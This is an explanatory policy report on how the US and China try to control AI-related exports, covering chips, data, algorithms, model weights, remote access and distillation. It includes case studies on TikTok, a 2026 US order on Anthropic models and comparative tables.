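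Under the rules of January 2000, companies could sell encryption of any strength to most foreign customers after a single technical review, and anyone could post source code online after notifying the government. Bernstein's case was only one reason for the change. Online shops needed strong encryption, American software companies were losing sales, and many members of Congress supported them. Researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries in 1999, so the controls no longer kept much encryption from foreign buyers. In 2015 researchers found that attackers could make many websites use the weak keys that the old controls had required for exported software.

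AI algorithms are like encryption in that nobody can withdraw one after it is published. Google researchers described the transformer in a public paper in 2017, and no export rule could restrict it now. But encryption ran on any home computer, while a better method for training large models still takes thousands of chips to use at full scale. The free speech argument may also be weaker for model weights than for source code, because people write source code partly for others to read, and nobody can read a trillion parameters.

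Companies can keep unpublished methods secret, but they may not notice when someone takes them. Starting in May 2022, Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, spent about a year copying hundreds of confidential files about the company's AI supercomputers to a personal account. Google discovered this only in late 2023, after he had presented his own start-up to investors in Beijing. An American jury convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026. A conviction may deter other engineers, but anyone who has read such files can still use what they learned.

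### How Beijing got a say over TikTok

China has had more success controlling the algorithm that chooses videos for TikTok's users. In August 2020 Donald Trump ordered the app's Chinese owner, ByteDance, to sell its American business. Beijing responded by adding algorithms to its export control list, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). The new entry covered technology that makes personalised recommendations, so ByteDance could not hand over TikTok's algorithm without a licence.

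The 2020 sale fell through for other reasons, but in 2024 Congress passed a law that banned the app unless ByteDance sold it. Beijing could now veto the most valuable part of any sale. It did not have to hunt for secret copies, because the buyers wanted a legal transfer and the negotiations were in the news for months. ByteDance could not defy Beijing because it earns most of its money in China.

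The TikTok sale closed in January 2026. Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and MGX, a state-backed fund in Abu Dhabi, each took 15% of a new company that runs the American app. ByteDance kept 19.9%, just under the legal limit of 20%, and other investors took the rest. ByteDance also kept the app's advertising and shopping businesses. Chinese officials had said in September 2025 that the deal would license the algorithm. The new company retrains the algorithm on American users' data, and Oracle keeps it on servers in the United States.

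Beijing's veto helped to turn a sale of TikTok's algorithm into a licence. Refusing outright would probably have led to a ban on the app in the United States, which would have gained China little, so the veto was more useful for setting terms than for blocking the sale. It protected China's ownership of the algorithm but not the algorithm's secrecy, since the new company has to work with the code to retrain it.

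China later used a similar power against Meta, which agreed in December 2025 to buy Manus, a Chinese AI start-up that had moved to Singapore. A Chinese security review led to the deal being reversed. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that under rules proposed in October 2026, such a deal would need an export licence even if the start-up had already moved abroad.

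### Data

Since April 2025, the US Justice Department has restricted sales of Americans' sensitive data to six countries, including China. The rule covers data such as genetic, medical and financial records when a deal involves more than a set number of people. It applies even if the seller has removed the names, because a buyer may still be able to identify the people. China's rules on outbound data apply to every destination.

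| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Destinations covered | China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba, Venezuela | All foreign countries |
| Lowest threshold | Genetic data on more than 100 people | Any "important data", meaning data whose leak could harm national security, the economy or public safety |
| Highest threshold | Linked identifiers, such as a device number with an email address, for more than 100,000 people | Ordinary personal information on more than 1 million people in a year |
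| Above the threshold | Sales banned; contracts with suppliers, employees and investors allowed if the company meets security requirements | Government security assessment before the data leave |

Both governments depend largely on companies to report on themselves. An American data broker might sell data to a firm in a third country that passes it on to China. The American rule requires the broker to forbid this in the contract, but the broker can't easily see whether the buyer complies. Rules about sales also don't stop theft. In 2015 the US government disclosed that hackers, whom officials linked to China, had taken background-check records on about 21.5 million people. Nobody can undo a leak of fingerprints or genomes, because victims can't change them as they would a password.

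The rules give neither side much leverage over the other, despite the slogan that data is the new oil. AI developers get most of their training text from the public internet, and a Chinese laboratory doesn't need Americans' bank records to build a better model. The American rule is a security measure, so Washington would find it hard to justify relaxing it in return for a trade concession. China's rules matter more to foreign companies that operate there, such as carmakers that want to send driving data to engineers at home. Beijing raised its thresholds in March 2024, when it was trying to win back foreign investors. The change won some goodwill from companies, but no foreign government is known to have made a concession in return.

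China now proposes to use data rules to control models as well. *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), by the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, explains that the October draft would ban exports of models trained on China's "core data", its most sensitive category. Models trained on "important data" would need a licence, even if the data never left China. A developer could avoid this requirement if important data made up no more than 0.1% of the training material and several other conditions were met. Regulators can't determine that percentage from the weights alone, so they would have to take the developer's word for it or examine the training data.

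### Closed weights and open weights

The United States introduced an export control on model weights in January 2025 but never enforced it. The control covered closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private, if they were trained using at least 10²⁶ operations. According to FedScoop's *Biden administration unveils export controls on AI models, chips*, the government wanted to keep these models from people who might use them for biological weapons, cyberattacks or mass surveillance. The control excluded open-weight models because anyone could already download them.

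The control on model weights was part of Biden's diffusion rule, which the Trump administration dropped two days before companies had to comply (WilmerHale, *US Export Controls On "AI Diffusion" Officially Paused*, 2025). The entry for weights formally remained until November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster. American companies already had strong commercial reasons to guard their best weights, so the control would have mattered mainly when they wanted to run a model in data centres abroad.

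China began building its own control in October 2026. MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), an announcement by the commerce and science ministries, proposes adding 23 AI technologies to the export control list. Exports of a model's weights, source code and training methods would need a licence if the model met any one of three tests:

- training used at least 10²⁶ operations;
- the model has at least two trillion parameters;
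- it ranks among the world's top ten on a measure such as performance, usage or safety.

No released Chinese model met the first test at the time. ChinaTalk reported in October that the largest training runs for these models had used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the threshold. Only four Chinese models had two trillion parameters, though several companies were close. The third test is the broadest, because rankings differ and a model needs to reach the top ten in only one.

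The draft does not cover anything already public, so companies have a reason to release large models before the rules become final. The government also plans to grant automatic licences for open-source releases. It probably wants to keep the influence that China's open-weight models have won abroad while gaining the power to stop a particular release. The list was still a draft in mid-November, but exporters have had to register transfers of these technologies since 16 October.

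A Chinese threat to withhold weights would apply only to future models. Foreign companies that already run a Chinese model could keep using it indefinitely, but they would miss the next version. They would fall behind slowly, as buyers do when chips are cut off, except that they could also make as many copies of the old model as they liked.

Nobody can undo the release of a model's weights, even if the release was unintended. In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted the weights on a public forum. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but many people had already saved them.

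The best chance of stopping a theft is inside the data centre. The text that customers receive from a model takes up far less space than the model's weights, so a company can limit how fast data leave the computers that store the weights. At ten megabits a second, a one-terabyte file would take more than nine days to copy, long enough for security staff to notice. Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it had introduced such limits, and governments could require them. The limits would not help much if an employee with enough authority switched them off or carried a drive out of the building.

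### Who may use a model

A company can also keep its weights and let customers use the model over the internet. The US government tried to control that access in June 2026, shortly after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. Another American company had told senior officials that researchers could get round the model's safeguards and use it to find unknown flaws in software. On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreigner access to Fable 5 or the related Mythos 5. The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States.

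Anthropic could not tell at short notice which of its users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone. The company complained that officials had shown it only "verbal evidence" of a narrow weakness, according to LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access*. On 26 June Lutnick let selected partners use Mythos 5. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Anthropic restored worldwide access to Fable 5 on 1 July, after the government lifted its restrictions.

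The order also had a doubtful legal basis. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the department had said in three opinions between 2009 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export. Congress was considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the department power over remote access, and this suggests that some members thought it lacked that power. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

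The episode shows that access control is easy to reverse, unlike a release of weights. Washington cut off foreign users within hours and restored their access within three weeks. But Americans lost access too, and a company that lost its AI service without warning might well choose an open-weight model next time.

More selective controls require companies to know who their customers are. Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why* cites a report that OpenAI and Google had sold AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. The Pentagon lists all three parent companies as having likely ties to the Chinese military, but American export law did not stop the sales.

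### Renting chips through the cloud

A Chinese company can avoid the export controls by renting chips in another country. In January 2024 the Biden administration proposed making American cloud companies check the identity of foreign customers and report large training runs, but it left office without finishing the rule. The Trump administration's rule of November 2026 goes further. It also avoids some of the legal doubt about remote access because it requires a licence for the chips, based on who will use them.

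The licence requirement applies when a data centre, or group of linked data centres, gives Chinese companies access to more than a set amount of computing power. The limit is about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to a calculation reported in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 750 of them perform about 2.3 × 10²⁴ in 90 days, a little less than DeepSeek used to train V3. A run of 10²⁶ operations would take them more than ten years.

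A Chinese company could rent 700 chips at each of several unconnected sites, but slow links between the sites would make it hard to train one model on all of them. The rule exempts commercial recommendation systems such as those in online shops and social media, so ByteDance could probably still rent chips to recommend videos.

The rule also covers chips already abroad. An operator that starts renting them to Chinese companies above the limit needs permission, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. Some operators that were already doing so must obtain it by 17 February 2027. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that the rule applies when someone else uses the chips to train a model for a Chinese company. Chip sellers must ask data centres about their customers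 and treat a refusal to answer as a warning sign.

This is more practical than trying to control a file, because the operator can lock a customer out. But the operator may not know who the real customer is if they use a front company, and a customer that is locked out keeps any model it has already trained and copied.

Early reports suggest that the rule could slow some Chinese developers considerably. Moonshot, which rents much of its computing power abroad, usually releases a major model about every six months. Unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) say it expects that gap to grow to a year or more if it loses all overseas access. The company was already looking for more chips to rent in Europe. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Paul Triolo said the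 effect would differ between companies. Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on overseas data centres, while some others combine Nvidia chips with Chinese ones.

### Distillation

Distillation lets a developer copy some of a model's abilities without obtaining its weights. The developer sends the model questions, collects the answers and trains another model on them. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had linked nearly 200 million exchanges with its Claude models to suspected distillation by Chinese developers including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI. Moonshot had already denied that its Kimi K3 model owed its performance to distillation, and credited changes to the model's design.

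If those exchanges averaged 1,000 words each, they contained about 200 billion words. That is less than 2% of the text DeepSeek used to train V3, but it can be especially useful text, such as worked solutions to hard problems. Kyle Chan of Brookings told VOA that distillation mostly affects post-training, when developers refine what a model can do. They still need a great deal of computing power for the earlier stage, when the model learns its basic abilities. If he is right, blocking distillation should soon delay smaller updates, while limits on rented chips should delay the next major models.

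Companies can detect a single account that sends millions of similar questions, but they have more trouble when the questions come from many accounts or when developers buy records of other people's conversations with the model. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that foreign developers have bought such records, which came from legitimate accounts. The company that runs the model sees nothing unusual because the customers were genuine, and it can't withdraw the answers afterwards.

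Governments also disagree about whether distillation is wrong. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* notes that it is legal and common outside China too, although American companies forbid customers to train rival models on their models' outputs. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, carried by the newspaper, found that the practice had spread from universities into ordinary industry with Beijing's encouragement. American officials raised the issue at a meeting in Chengdu in July. Chinese officials called distillation a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft, but made no firm commitment.

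Later that month, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions against Chinese firms that secretly distil American models on an industrial scale. China promised countermeasures if Washington used the accusations to hold back Chinese developers. Washington is not known to have carried out the threat, so the measures in force are mainly the companies' own. OpenAI suspended users affiliated with Alibaba, and Anthropic blocks accounts it suspects.

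There is some evidence that these defences work. One of The Business Times' unnamed sources attributed part of the delay to GLM-5.5, Z.AI's next major model, to better safeguards. But American AI companies have a commercial interest in blaming distillation for their rivals' success, and counting exchanges doesn't show how much a model gained from them. Independent researchers could test this by training two copies of the same model, one with a rival's answers and one without, and comparing the results.

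An agreement on distillation would also need a definition acceptable to companies in both countries. According to a South China Morning Post report cited by Tom's Hardware, the American company Thinking Machines used several other models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, to generate early training data for one of its own models. A ban on all training with another model's answers would prohibit that too. A narrower rule against fake accounts and broken contracts would be easier to defend and closer to what Chinese officials said in Chengdu they might accept.

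### Which tools work on which inputs

Besides using export licences and inspection, governments can limit who may use something that stays with its owner (access control) and set rules for how the owner must guard it (security requirements).

| Tool | Chips | Data | Algorithms | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export licence | Works, with leaks: few makers and bulky goods, though smugglers get some through | Partly works: companies obey, but buyers can pass copies on | Partly works on company sales, as with TikTok; fails once published | Partly works on closed models; fails after a release or theft |
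| Access control | Partly works: a cloud company can lock out a customer but may not know who owns it | Partly works: users can analyse data on the owner's computers, but may copy what they see | Partly works: customers never see the code, but employees do | Works against copying the file, since customers get only answers; partly works against distillation |
| Security requirement | Partly works: it stops theft but not a dishonest owner | Partly works: it makes theft harder, but many firms hold the same data | Partly works: it protects files but not what employees remember | Partly works: limits on outgoing data slow a thief, but an insider may switch them off |
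| Inspection | Partly works: inspectors can count chips but can't easily see what they compute | Fails: a copy leaves nothing missing | Fails: research needs few chips and little space | Fails at finding hidden copies; can check how a known site guards the original |
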